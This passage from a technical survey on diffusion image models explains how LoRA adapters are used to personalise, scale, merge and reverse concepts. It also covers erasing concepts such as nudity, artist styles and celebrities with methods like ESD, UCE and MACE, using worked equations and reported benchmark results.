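The learned ranks also give some indication of which layers carry the new concept. Cross-attention layers reached the maximum rank of 512 more often than self-attention layers did, and many layers of both kinds fell to rank 1. The pattern was mostly the same across subjects. This agrees with Kumari and colleagues' finding that cross-attention changes most.

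This result can be reconciled with T-LoRA, where cross-attention adapters had especially low effective ranks in the same model. $D$ counts the components that a layer may use, and many of them can point in similar directions, so a layer with rank 512 in LoRA² could still make a fairly simple change. The rank that a layer receives is therefore an uncertain guide to how much of the concept it contains.

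*Diffu-LoRA* reaches uneven ranks by removing components. Each matrix starts with 32 components, each scaled by a number called a gate. Training updates the components on one part of the data and the gates on another, so that a component isn't kept merely for memorising the pictures it was trained on. After 20 steps, the method begins removing the components with the lowest gates, and it stops when half are left.

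In a test on 12 subjects with Stable Diffusion 1.5, uneven ranks raised the average DINO score from 0.457 to 0.477 and the average CLIP-T score from 0.248 to 0.260, compared with ordinary LoRA on the same layers. They also gave the highest CLIP-T score on every subject. All the DINO scores are low compared with the 0.668 that Ruiz and colleagues reported. Training lasted only 200 steps, so the models may not have fully learned the subjects. The test therefore supports using uneven ranks for short runs, but is weaker evidence for using them in well-trained adapters.

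### Using a reference picture without fine-tuning

Another approach stores nothing about the subject in the weights. The user supplies a reference picture with the prompt, and a network already trained to use such pictures generates the subject. In one common design, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors that enter the denoising network through extra cross-attention layers. The developer trains these parts once, on many subjects, and they then work for subjects outside the training data.

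*CRAFT* (2026) describes the field as dominated by general models trained on hundreds of thousands to millions of pairs, each with a reference picture and a picture of the same subject in a new scene. These models are faster to use than fine-tuning. *SwiftPie* (2026) says fine-tuning takes minutes per subject, while its own method generates a picture in a single denoising step.

Mao and colleagues designed RealCustom++ to keep the reference picture's background out of the generated image. To put a toy sloth in a jungle, it runs two branches at every denoising step. The first uses only the prompt "toy in the jungle", and its attention to the word "toy" gives a mask of where the toy should be. The second adds information from the reference picture, but only inside the mask, so the text alone controls the jungle. On SD-XL, RealCustom++ scored 7.48 percent higher on prompt fidelity and 3.04 percent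 higher on likeness than the best earlier methods. JiMeng, a Chinese image service, uses it.

Fine-tuning still has an advantage with intricate subjects. *Decomposing Subject-Driven Image Generation via Intermediate Structural Prediction* (2026) explains that many encoders summarise a subject in one vector, which tends to average out fine patterns, lettering and textures. It credits DreamBooth with "remarkable identity preservation", but notes that it takes a lot of computation for each subject. *CopyCat* (2026) finds a similar weakness and attributes it to training that rewards getting the general identity right more than matching details exactly.

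Fine-tuning on the subject can also improve a model that already accepts reference pictures. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025) aims to avoid such training but acknowledges that it can improve both the subject's details and the match to the prompt.

Pictures with several subjects are a less clear case. *PSR* (2025) says methods without fine-tuning are still limited at making them, and that recent ones are hard to extend to larger sets of reference pictures. But fine-tuned models also have problems. In one of Kumari and colleagues' examples, DreamBooth left out the cat in three of four pictures that should have shown a cat and a wooden pot.

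These are mostly researchers' accounts of why competing methods fall short, and they don't measure how large the remaining gap is. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) compares its method directly with DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, but those two train on every available picture of a subject, up to 15, while its own method uses three by default. This matches how people use the two approaches, but the comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of more pictures.

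On this evidence, fine-tuning makes most sense when exact markings or lettering matter, when the user has many pictures of the subject, or when they plan to generate enough images to justify the training time.

LoRA is also useful in reference-image models. CRAFT trains adapters on 10,000 reference pictures to improve likeness in general, and CopyCat adds a small adapter after a few seconds of training. These adapters don't store a particular subject, so the same file works for every reference picture.

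## Scaling, reversing and combining adapters

A user can scale a LoRA adapter, reverse its sign or add it to another adapter without further training. If $\Delta W$ is the adapter's correction to one layer, the adjusted layer is

$$W = W_0 + m\,\Delta W$$

Setting the multiplier $m$ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 applies the adapter as trained. In the earlier rank-1 example, the adapter added $(2, 1)$ to the layer's output for the input $(1, 0)$, changing it from $(1, 3)$ to $(3, 4)$. At $m = 0.5$ it adds $(1, 0.5)$, and at $m = -1$ it subtracts $(2, 1)$, which gives $(-1, 2)$. The multiplier scales the correction but doesn't change which input patterns trigger it.

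A multiplier of $m = 0$ turns the adapter off, and a negative multiplier changes the original model in the opposite direction. If an adapter makes people look older, a negative multiplier should make them look younger than the original model would.

Adding two adapters gives $W_0 + m_1\Delta W_1 + m_2\Delta W_2$. The sum of two rank-4 corrections can have rank up to 8.

### Why the picture doesn't change in proportion

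For a fixed input, doubling $m$ doubles what the adapter adds to one layer's output. The effect on the finished picture is less regular. Take two adapted layers in a row and ignore everything between them:

$$(W_2 + m\Delta_2)(W_1 + m\Delta_1)x = W_2W_1x + m\,(W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2W_1)x + m^2\,\Delta_2\Delta_1x$$

The last term grows with the square of $m$, so it is the same at $m = -1$ as at $m = 1$, and reversing the sign doesn't exactly reverse the effect. A diffusion model has many such layers and runs them at every denoising step, using the previous step's output, so these deviations can build up.

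The softmax in the attention layers also limits the effect. Suppose an image position divides its attention equally between two words, and the adapter raises the score of one by $2m$. That word's share of the attention rises from 50 percent at $m = 0$ to 88 percent at $m = 1$, but only to 98 percent at $m = 2$ and 99.8 percent at $m = 3$.

### Concept Sliders

Ordinary DreamBooth training with LoRA uses only $m = 1$, so the model's behavior at $m = -1$ is a by-product of that training. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained adapters, mostly on SD-XL, for use at many multipliers. Each adapter controls one attribute, such as age or the weather.

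To make an age slider from text, they choose a target prompt $c$, such as "person", and two opposing prompts $c_+$ and $c_-$, such as "old person" and "young person". The frozen model estimates the noise for all three. The adapter then learns to produce the following estimate when the prompt is only "person":

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) + \eta\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_-)\right]$$

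This resembles classifier-free guidance, with "young person" replacing the empty prompt in the bracket. The bracketed term moves the image towards one more likely to show an old person and less likely to show a young one. During training, $\eta$ sets the strength of this change. Afterwards the user can change $m$ instead, which Gandikota and colleagues say has the same effect as retraining with a different $\eta$. The formula defines only the positive direction, but in their examples a negative $m$ produced the opposite change.

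A single pair of prompts can include unwanted differences. If the model's typical old person is more often a man than its typical young person, the slider will change gender along with age. Adding up the bracket over several pairs, each naming the same race or gender on both sides, cancels out this trait. This step reduced the share of pictures in which the age slider changed apparent race or gender from 36 percent to 10 percent. Training full weights instead of a low-rank adapter also made the edit less precise, with such changes in 19 percent of pictures.

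Some attributes are hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow. For these, the researchers use pairs of pictures that differ only in the attribute. With $x^A$ showing small eyes and $x^B$ large ones, they minimise

$$\|\epsilon_{-}(x^A_t, t) - \epsilon\|^2 + \|\epsilon_{+}(x^B_t, t) - \epsilon\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_-$ and $\epsilon_+$ are the model's noise estimates with the same adapter at a negative and a positive multiplier. To see why this isolates the difference, suppose the original model's estimates fall short of the true noise by $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the adapter adds $\delta$ to one estimate and subtracts $\delta$ from the other. The loss is lowest at $\delta = (r_B - r_A)/2$. Anything that $r_A$ and $r_B$ have in common, such as an unexpected hair colour, cancels out.

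The eye-size slider enlarged the eyes by 175 percent, close to the 184 percent in the training pairs. Custom Diffusion enlarged them by 97 percent and Textual Inversion by 81 percent, and both changed the rest of the picture far more than the slider did. Those two methods learn what the training pictures have in common, so they also picked up the blonde hair and blue eyes that were frequent in them.

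Gandikota and colleagues compared their text-based sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture by changing the prompt and adjusting cross-attention. The table shows how much closer each edit brought the picture to a description of the attribute (higher is better) and how different the whole picture looked afterwards, measured by LPIPS (lower is better).

| | Gain, Prompt-to-Prompt | Gain, slider | LPIPS, Prompt-to-Prompt | LPIPS, slider |
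|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 | 3.93 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 5.59 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 | 7.60 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The low LPIPS is partly due to switching the adapter on late. The original model runs the first, noisiest steps alone, and these largely determine the composition. Starting the adapter late also makes the edit somewhat weaker.

Sliders can also correct faults. Raters found distorted hands in 62 percent of 150 ordinary SD-XL pictures but in only 22 percent of 150 made with a "fix hands" slider. That slider was trained on prompts alone, so the model could evidently already draw better hands than it usually did. A general "repair" slider made pictures look more realistic in 80 percent of 250 pairs.

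### Choosing the multiplier

The useful range of multipliers differs between sliders. Gandikota and colleagues tested 15 sliders at 12 multipliers each. Attributes with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap, changed about equally in both directions. Sliders for attributes without one, such as glasses, had little effect at negative multipliers, presumably because a face without glasses has none to remove.

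*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) found that equal steps in the multiplier often change the picture by unequal amounts. An age slider may skip from youth to old age between two neighbouring settings and then hardly change. The paper's procedure tests multipliers up to 16 and looks for the largest one at which the attribute is still strong relative to the change in the rest of the picture. It then spaces the settings so that each adds about the same amount of the attribute. This raised Concept Sliders from 2.26 to 3.11 on images, on the paper's combined score for range, smoothness and preservation. The procedure takes 390 test pictures and about half an hour per attribute, so it is more practical for a slider that many people will use.

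### Turning a lamp on and off

Switching a lamp on or off looks like an ideal case for a reversible adapter. Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, trained one on an image-editing model with about 320 pairs of interior pictures, each pair showing a room with a lamp on and off. They ran the model with the adapter at $+s$ and at $-s$ on the same noisy input and took the difference:

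$$\Delta = \frac{v(+s) - v(-s)}{2s}$$

Here $v$ is the model's velocity estimate. The subtraction removes whatever is the same at both signs, including the $m^2$ term in the two-layer example. One part of the loss then requires the $\Delta$ for turning the lamp on to be the opposite of the $\Delta$ for turning it off. The original model's estimate wasn't used as the reference because that model often adds a glowing lamp without lighting the room.

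Even so, they use the negative multiplier only during training and turn the lamp off with a separate adapter. Turning a lamp off is a different task from adding light, because a bright lamp can overexpose the wall behind it, and the model then has to generate texture that is missing from the picture.

The results are promising. In the switching-on test, an AI judge gave the method 1.92 out of 2 for changing the lamp's state, though in 7.7 percent of cases the method had mostly brightened the whole picture. LightLab, an earlier system, scored 2.00 but used this shortcut in 30 percent of cases. For switching off, the new method scored 1.69, with a shortcut rate of 31 percent. These figures are consistent with test sets of only 13 and 16 pictures, so small differences mean little.

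### A space of fine-tuned people

Concept Sliders require a training run for each attribute. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid and colleagues (2024) instead looked for useful directions in a large collection of already trained adapters.

"Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models" generated a set of pictures for each of about 65,000 artificial people and trained a rank-1 DreamBooth adapter on each set, using a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each adapter is a list of about 100,000 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most, reduced this space to 1,000 dimensions. Any point in the smaller space can be turned back into a working adapter.

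To edit a person, the researchers used labels such as "beard" to find the direction $n$ that best separates adapters of bearded people from the rest. Adding a multiple of $n$ to one person's adapter gives that person a beard in every picture the resulting model makes. The researchers used a face-recognition network to measure how well the edits preserved identity. After an edit that narrowed the eyes, similarity to the original face was 0.72, compared with 0.53 for a Concept Slider and 0.52 for a changed prompt. For two larger edits, to gender and weight, it was 0.45, compared with 0.33 for the sliders. The researchers set the strength of the edits from the range found among the new adapters. That range may not suit sliders, so the comparison could understate the performance of a well-adjusted slider.

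The researchers also sampled new people by drawing each of the 1,000 coordinates at random from a normal distribution with the mean and spread found in the collection. The resulting models generated realistic faces that stayed consistent from picture to picture. The faces shared features such as the jawline with the closest person in the collection but weren't copies of that person.

The space also helps when only one photograph is available. Ordinary DreamBooth with LoRA overfits to the single image, and its face similarity was 0.43 on 100 test faces. Restricting training to the 1,000 coordinates raised the similarity to 0.64, close to the 0.69 that DreamBooth reached with several pictures per person. The collection already captures how faces vary, so the photograph only has to determine which face it is.

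Attributes that often occur together, such as being male and having a beard, are partly mixed in the edit directions, although larger collections of adapters reduced this mixing. People with rare features come out as the nearest face the space can represent. The same approach worked for dog breeds and cars, but with only 120 and 197 adapters, respectively, and no comparable measurements.

### Why two adapters interfere

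All these adapters were trained the same way, and the edit directions were derived from data on thousands of people. Users more often want to add together two unrelated adapters, perhaps one for their dog and one for a watercolour style. Whether this works depends on how much the adapters overlap, both in the inputs they respond to and in the changes they make.

Suppose that for some input the dog adapter adds the vector $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and the style adapter adds $b_2$. Later layers detect each concept by measuring how much of its vector is present.

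| $b_2$ | Sum | Amount of $b_1$ | Amount of $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$ | $(1.8, 0.6)$ | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| $(-0.8, 0.6)$ | $(0.2, 0.6)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When two adapters' vectors are at right angles, each concept has the strength its adapter was trained for. When the vectors point in similar directions, both concepts come out too strong, and when they point in opposing directions, they mostly cancel. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats being nearly orthogonal as the condition for adding changes safely.

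Overlap in what two adapters respond to matters most when their subjects are similar. Suppose the encoded names of two dogs are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and each adapter responds in proportion to how much of its own dog's name is present. At full strength, the first adapter adds $(1, 0)$ and the second adds $(0, 1)$. With both on, a prompt for the first dog also triggers the second adapter at 0.8 of its strength, so the total is $(1, 0.8)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, and the first dog takes on much of the second dog's appearance.

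A common response is to give the adapters weights that add up to 1. If each weight is one half, the total becomes $(0.5, 0.4)$. The first dog's traits are half as strong, but the proportion of unwanted traits is unchanged.

### Three remedies

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Mix-of-Show*, replace the weighted sum with a small optimisation. They first run the model with each adapter separately and record the inputs $X_i$ that reach each layer. They then look for one matrix that gives every concept's inputs the same outputs as its own adapter did:

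$$W = \arg\min_W \sum_i \|(W_0 + \Delta W_i)X_i - WX_i\|^2$$

In the two-dog example, the correction that does this is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -4/3\\ 0 & 5/3\end{pmatrix}$$

which maps $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1)$, with no mixing. Its entries grow as the two names become more alike, and if the names were identical, no matrix could separate the dogs. Gu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA training leads towards this problem, because it puts most of a subject's identity in the adapter and leaves the word vectors similar. They therefore train richer word vectors, with a separate version for each layer, to hold more of the identity.

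Likeness, measured with CLIP, fell from 0.816 to 0.701 when ordinary adapters were averaged. With the richer word vectors, averaging lowered the score from 0.843 to 0.749, while the optimisation lowered it only to 0.818. The damage was worst for people and characters, where the score for ordinary adapters fell from 0.761 to 0.555. Pictures made with only the class noun scored 0.471, so not much of the identity was left. Averaging improved prompt fidelity, presumably because a model that has partly lost a subject draws a generic one, which is easier to fit to the prompt.

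Even when adapters are merged well, two subjects may not appear correctly in one picture. *LoRA-Composer* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows pictures made with Mix-of-Show in which one of the requested dogs is missing or has the wrong colour. The LoRA-Composer method keeps the adapters separate and applies each one only inside a box that the user draws.

A box doesn't help with a style, which has to cover the whole picture. In *ZipLoRA*, Shah, Ruiz and colleagues (2023) combine one subject with one style. They noticed that setting the smallest 90 percent of the entries in a correction to zero made no visible difference, so two adapters should be able to share a matrix without using the same parts. ZipLoRA learns one coefficient for each column of each correction. Its loss keeps the merged model's output close to that of each adapter on its own and penalises large coefficients for both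 adapters in the same column.

Merging a subject adapter and a style adapter with ZipLoRA takes 100 training steps. In pairwise comparisons, people preferred ZipLoRA to simple addition 82.7 percent of the time. Likeness to the subject rose from 0.357 to 0.420 on DINO, while the match to the style stayed about the same (0.699 against 0.702). The scores cover only four subjects in eight styles. ZipLoRA also can't separate style from content if the style adapter failed to do so. One watercolour adapter had learned the cliff in its training picture, and the cliff then appeared behind every subject.

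Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, avoid merging by teaching one model several concepts in turn. For each concept, they change only the individual entries of the cross-attention key and value matrices that matter for its pictures but not for 20 unrelated prompts. If an earlier concept used some of these entries, a penalty keeps those close to both their previous and their original values.

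The table gives their results after seven concepts. The scores are CLIP similarities times 100, and the last column is the extra time merging takes.

| | Likeness, one concept | Likeness, several | Prompt fidelity, several | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix-of-Show | 75.86 | 65.26 | 70.62 | 727 s |
| Orthogonal Adaptation | 74.67 | 66.37 | 69.20 | 42 s |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.88 | 67.21 | 79.22 | 0 s |

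Orthogonal Adaptation, an earlier method, trains each adapter from the start to respond to different input directions. The new method improves on it mainly in following prompts with several concepts. This result calls for some caution because the team scored only the best of 50 pictures per prompt and had to write its own version of Orthogonal Adaptation. With the new method, once several concepts share the same entries, the user can no longer turn one down or remove it without affecting the others.

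ZipLoRA is the most direct way to combine a subject and a style that already have separate adapters. Mix-of-Show suits combining existing adapters for several subjects, although it works best if their owners trained them with its richer word vectors. Training in sequence makes sense for someone who has all the pictures and keeps adding concepts to one model.

### Subtracting an adapter to remove a concept

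If adding an adapter strengthens a concept, subtracting it should weaken the concept. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) made this a general technique in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, then subtract the difference from the original model to make it worse at the fine-tuning task. They used this to reduce toxic text and to remove an image model's ability to read text. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) applies the idea to diffusion models.

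The operation becomes less selective at larger negative multipliers. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured this in image classifiers by applying differences taken from one model to another. At a multiplier of $-0.5$, accuracy on the unwanted task fell by 23.0 points, while accuracy on two other tasks fell by 1.0 and 1.7. At $-1$, the losses were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Beyond that, all three fell together, and near complete forgetting, removing the last eight points of accuracy on the unwanted task lowered accuracy on another task by 25 points. Image generators may have different limits, but the two-layer formula is a reason to expect side effects at large multipliers there too.

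A more basic problem is that an adapter contains only what training added to the model, not everything the model has learned about the concept. Suppose the original model already produces 0.3 units of a dog's characteristic vector for one prompt and 0.6 for another, and the adapter adds 1 unit to both. A multiplier of $-0.3$ brings the first to zero but leaves 0.3 in the second. A multiplier of $-0.6$ brings the second to zero but pushes the first to $-0.3$, which may distort the picture. No single multiplier works for both, and a prompt that doesn't trigger the adapter keeps whatever the original model produced. Reliable removal therefore requires training aimed at removal.

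## Erasing a concept with the same training methods

Most erasure methods keep the training step that personalises a model and change what the network has to predict. In DreamBooth, the correct answer for "a [V] dog" is the noise that went into a photograph of the dog. In erasure, the correct answer for the unwanted prompt is a noise estimate that leads to a different picture. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the general form as

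$$\min_\theta\; \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{erase}}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c_{\text{target}})\|_2^2$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ for the copy in training. Methods differ in the target they choose and in the weights they change.

A more obvious method is to maximize the denoising loss on the concept's pictures instead of minimizing it. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), from the group behind Custom Diffusion, first tried this with a penalty on large weight changes and reported worse results on closely related concepts. A likely reason is that many different wrong predictions increase the denoising loss, whereas a fixed target trains the network toward one specific prediction.

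### The ESD target

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They start from the model they would like to have, in which a picture becomes less likely the more it looks like the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

$P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the original model's probability of generating the picture $x$, $P_{\theta^*}(c|x)$ is the probability that $x$ shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. At $\eta = 1$, a picture with a 90 percent probability of showing the concept becomes nine times rarer relative to one with a 10 percent probability.

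A diffusion model outputs noise estimates and not probabilities, so the formula needs converting.

1. By Bayes' rule, $P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x)$.
2. Put this into the formula, take logarithms, and take the slope with respect to $x$. $P(c)$ doesn't depend on the picture, so it drops out:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x|c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

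3. At any given noise level, the noise estimate is this kind of slope times a fixed negative number. Every term contains the same number, so it cancels and leaves the training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

Suppose the frozen model's estimate is $(0.2, 0.1)$ without a prompt and $(0.6, 0.1)$ with the concept's name. The difference is $(0.4, 0)$. At $\eta = 1$ the target is $(0.2, 0.1) - (0.4, 0) = (-0.2, 0.1)$, and at $\eta = 3$ it is $(-1.0, 0.1)$. The second entry stays at $0.1$ because the name has no effect on it.

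This is the classifier-free guidance formula with a scale of $-\eta$. When someone uses the edited model, ordinary guidance exaggerates the result. At a scale of 7.5, the first entry would be $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.4 = 3.2$ for the original model and $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.4) = -2.8$ for the edited one, provided training hasn't changed the edited model's estimate without a prompt.

ESD needs no pictures. At each training step, the network being trained partly denoises a random latent, using the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen model then estimates the noise in this latent twice, with and without the name, and these two estimates give the target. Training moves the network's own estimate, made with the name, towards that target. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 such steps, one example at a time, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. On Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth uses the same number of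 steps at half that learning rate. DreamBooth has to learn what the dog looks like from photographs, whereas ESD's frozen model already contains the concept and supplies the direction to move away from.

Raising $\eta$ above 1 removes slightly more of the concept but does much more harm to images of other things. With "nudity" as the concept, $\eta = 1$ removed 83 percent of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 percent. The figures were 88 and 14 percent at $\eta = 3$, and 92 and 34 percent at $\eta = 10$.

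### Choosing layers by where the concept turns up

Gandikota and colleagues train either the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) or the rest of the U-Net (ESD-u).

Training only the cross-attention layers, as ESD-x does, works well for erasing a named style. After ESD-x training on "Van Gogh", the model no longer produced his style when the prompt named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed parts of his style from images in those other painters' styles, because it altered layers that affect every image regardless of the prompt.

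That wider effect is useful for content that appears unrequested. Many of the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used to compare Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 never mention nudity, so blocking the model's response to a word leaves much of the nudity in place. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on these prompts, a nudity detector made 743 detections in the original model's pictures, 315 after ESD-x and 123 after ESD-u.

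In a test of style erasure, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Real works by that artist averaged 3.85, works by a similar human artist 3.16, and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. ESD-x lowered the imitations' average to 1.12. Using the artist's name as a negative prompt, which steers generation away from it without changing the weights, lowered the average only to 2.22.

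A rating of 1.12 is far below that of a similar human artist. A model that had never seen the artist's work might well have scored higher, since it could still have produced work in a related style. ESD's target lies past the unprompted estimate, in the direction away from the concept, so the model learns to avoid the style as well as to stop imitating it.

Whole classes of objects are harder to remove. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each to erase a different class, and had a classifier label the pictures. On average, it recognised the erased class in 12.6 percent of pictures, down from 78.2 percent. But it still recognised churches in 54.2 percent of pictures after they were erased. Erasure had removed the crosses but left the buildings, much as it removed the ribs of parachutes. Average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent, and to 49.4 percent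 when the French horn was erased.

### Replacing a concept with a broader one

Concept ablation, the method in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trains the model to draw another concept, called the anchor, in place of the unwanted one. The user picks an anchor that contains the unwanted concept or resembles it. For Grumpy Cat, a cat known from internet memes, the anchor is "cat", and the model learns to respond to "Grumpy Cat" as it responds to "cat".

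In one version, the target is the model's own noise estimate for the anchor prompt. If that estimate is $(0.3, 0.1)$ in the earlier example, training moves the estimate for the unwanted name toward $(0.3, 0.1)$ but not past it.

The other version is even closer to DreamBooth. The model generates pictures of ordinary cats, training pairs them with the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat", and the loss is the usual denoising loss. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) writes it as

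$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c^*)\|\,\right]$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy picture of an ordinary cat, $c^*$ is the encoded name of the unwanted concept and $w_t$ weights the noise levels. DreamBooth attaches one animal's appearance to a word that meant almost nothing, and this version attaches the appearance of cats in general to a word that meant one animal.

The approach depends on a good anchor. "Cat" is an easy choice for Grumpy Cat, but it is less clear what should replace "airplane". Concept ablation barely worked when Lu and colleagues tested it on ten ordinary object classes. They say it can remove specific features of a subject but not the subject itself.

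### Unified Concept Editing: solving for the weights

If the aim is only that one word should produce the cross-attention keys and values of another, no gradual training is necessary, because a formula gives the best new $W_K$ and $W_V$. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, use this in a method called UCE. For each matrix, they minimise

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2$$

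$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ is the replacement for each, and $P$ is a list of concepts to preserve. An artist's name gets the keys and values of "art", and "nudity" gets those of an empty prompt. Setting the slope of this sum to zero and solving for $W$ gives

$$W = \left(\sum_{c_i \in E} W_0c_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{c_j \in P} W_0c_jc_j^T\right)\left(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_jc_j^T\right)^{-1}$$

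The second bracket must have an inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which adapts UCE to produce sparse matrices, describes an extra term in the sum that guarantees one. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

A small case shows how the formula works and what can go wrong. Let $W_0$ leave its input unchanged, and let the encoded names be $(1, 0)$ for the artist to erase, $(0, 1)$ for "art" and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for a second artist with a similar style. If $P$ contains only "art", the solution is

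$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

This sends the first artist to $(0, 1)$, as intended. It also sends the second artist to $(0, 1.4)$, which has lost everything the two had in common. Adding the second artist to $P$ gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.32 & 0.24\\ 0.68 & 0.76\end{pmatrix}$$

Now the second artist comes out as $(0.4, 1.0)$, with half of the first number restored, but the erased artist comes out as $(0.32, 0.68)$, so it has partly returned. In two dimensions, one matrix can't satisfy all three conditions. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so one matrix can satisfy more conditions, but the conflict reappears when names are very similar or the lists grow long.

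Gandikota and colleagues looked for that limit by erasing some of 1,000 artists and preserving the rest. The table gives the results on ordinary prompts, where a higher CLIP score and a lower FID are better.

| Artists erased | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

In one test of UCE, the model worked almost normally after up to 100 erasures but was badly damaged at 500. Lu and colleagues, however, got a poor FID of 77.72 from UCE after erasing 100 artists. The length of the preservation list may explain the difference. The first test protected 900 other artists. In a parallel test with celebrities, Lu and colleagues protected 100 people, and UCE broke down after more than ten erasures.

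### MACE: one adapter for each erased concept

Lu and colleagues designed MACE to erase many concepts at once. They noticed that changing only a word's key and value can leave the concept in the rest of the prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between words. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's vector, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

MACE therefore has three stages.

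1. **Clean the other words.** A least-squares formula like UCE's changes $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that the words around "airplane" get the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky". The word "airplane" keeps its own for now.
2. **Train an adapter for each concept.** The original model draws eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation tool outlines it in each one. A LoRA adapter then trains for 50 steps to reduce the attention that the outlined area pays to the concept's name.
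3. **Merge the adapters.** A second least-squares formula finds a single matrix that reproduces each adapter's output for its own concept. Mix-of-Show merges added concepts in much the same way.

The adapters train mostly at noise levels between 200 and 400 out of 1,000. At higher levels, a portrait is still a vague face that could become anyone's. Changing the estimates there to erase Bill Clinton would also affect portraits of Bill Murray, who shares Clinton's first name.

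The main test erased 100 celebrities and checked 100 others with a face-recognition program. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the program recognised the right person.

| | Erased people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| Stage 1 only | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| With adapters, merged by weighted average | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| With adapters, merged by formula | 18.7 | 61.8 |
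| Full MACE, including the choice of noise levels | 4.3 | 84.6 |

Averaging the adapters erased the 100 people almost perfectly, but it also erased most of the other people. Adapters that remove concepts interfere with one another as much as adapters that add concepts do. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between erasing some concepts and preserving others worsens as the number of erasures rises from 10 to 100, and that erasing thousands could be a problem.

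They also compared methods on ten classes of objects, erasing one class at a time. The table shows the average percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised, which should be low in the first two columns and high in the last.

| | Erased object | Its synonyms | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
| Concept ablation | 98.3 | 83.4 | 98.6 |
| ESD-x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 |
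| ESD-u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 |

MACE does best overall, in a test that its own developers ran. UCE is close behind and much simpler.

An erasure can also stay in a separate file. Kim and Qi describe SPM, which stores an erasure in a one-dimensional adapter that a developer can train once and apply to different diffusion models. Presumably this works for the same reason that Krea's users can move an adapter from the base model to the distilled one. Developers can also fine-tune the text encoder, which then works in any model that uses the same text encoder, but the training requires a large, carefully prepared set of safe and unsafe examples.

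### Filtering the training data instead

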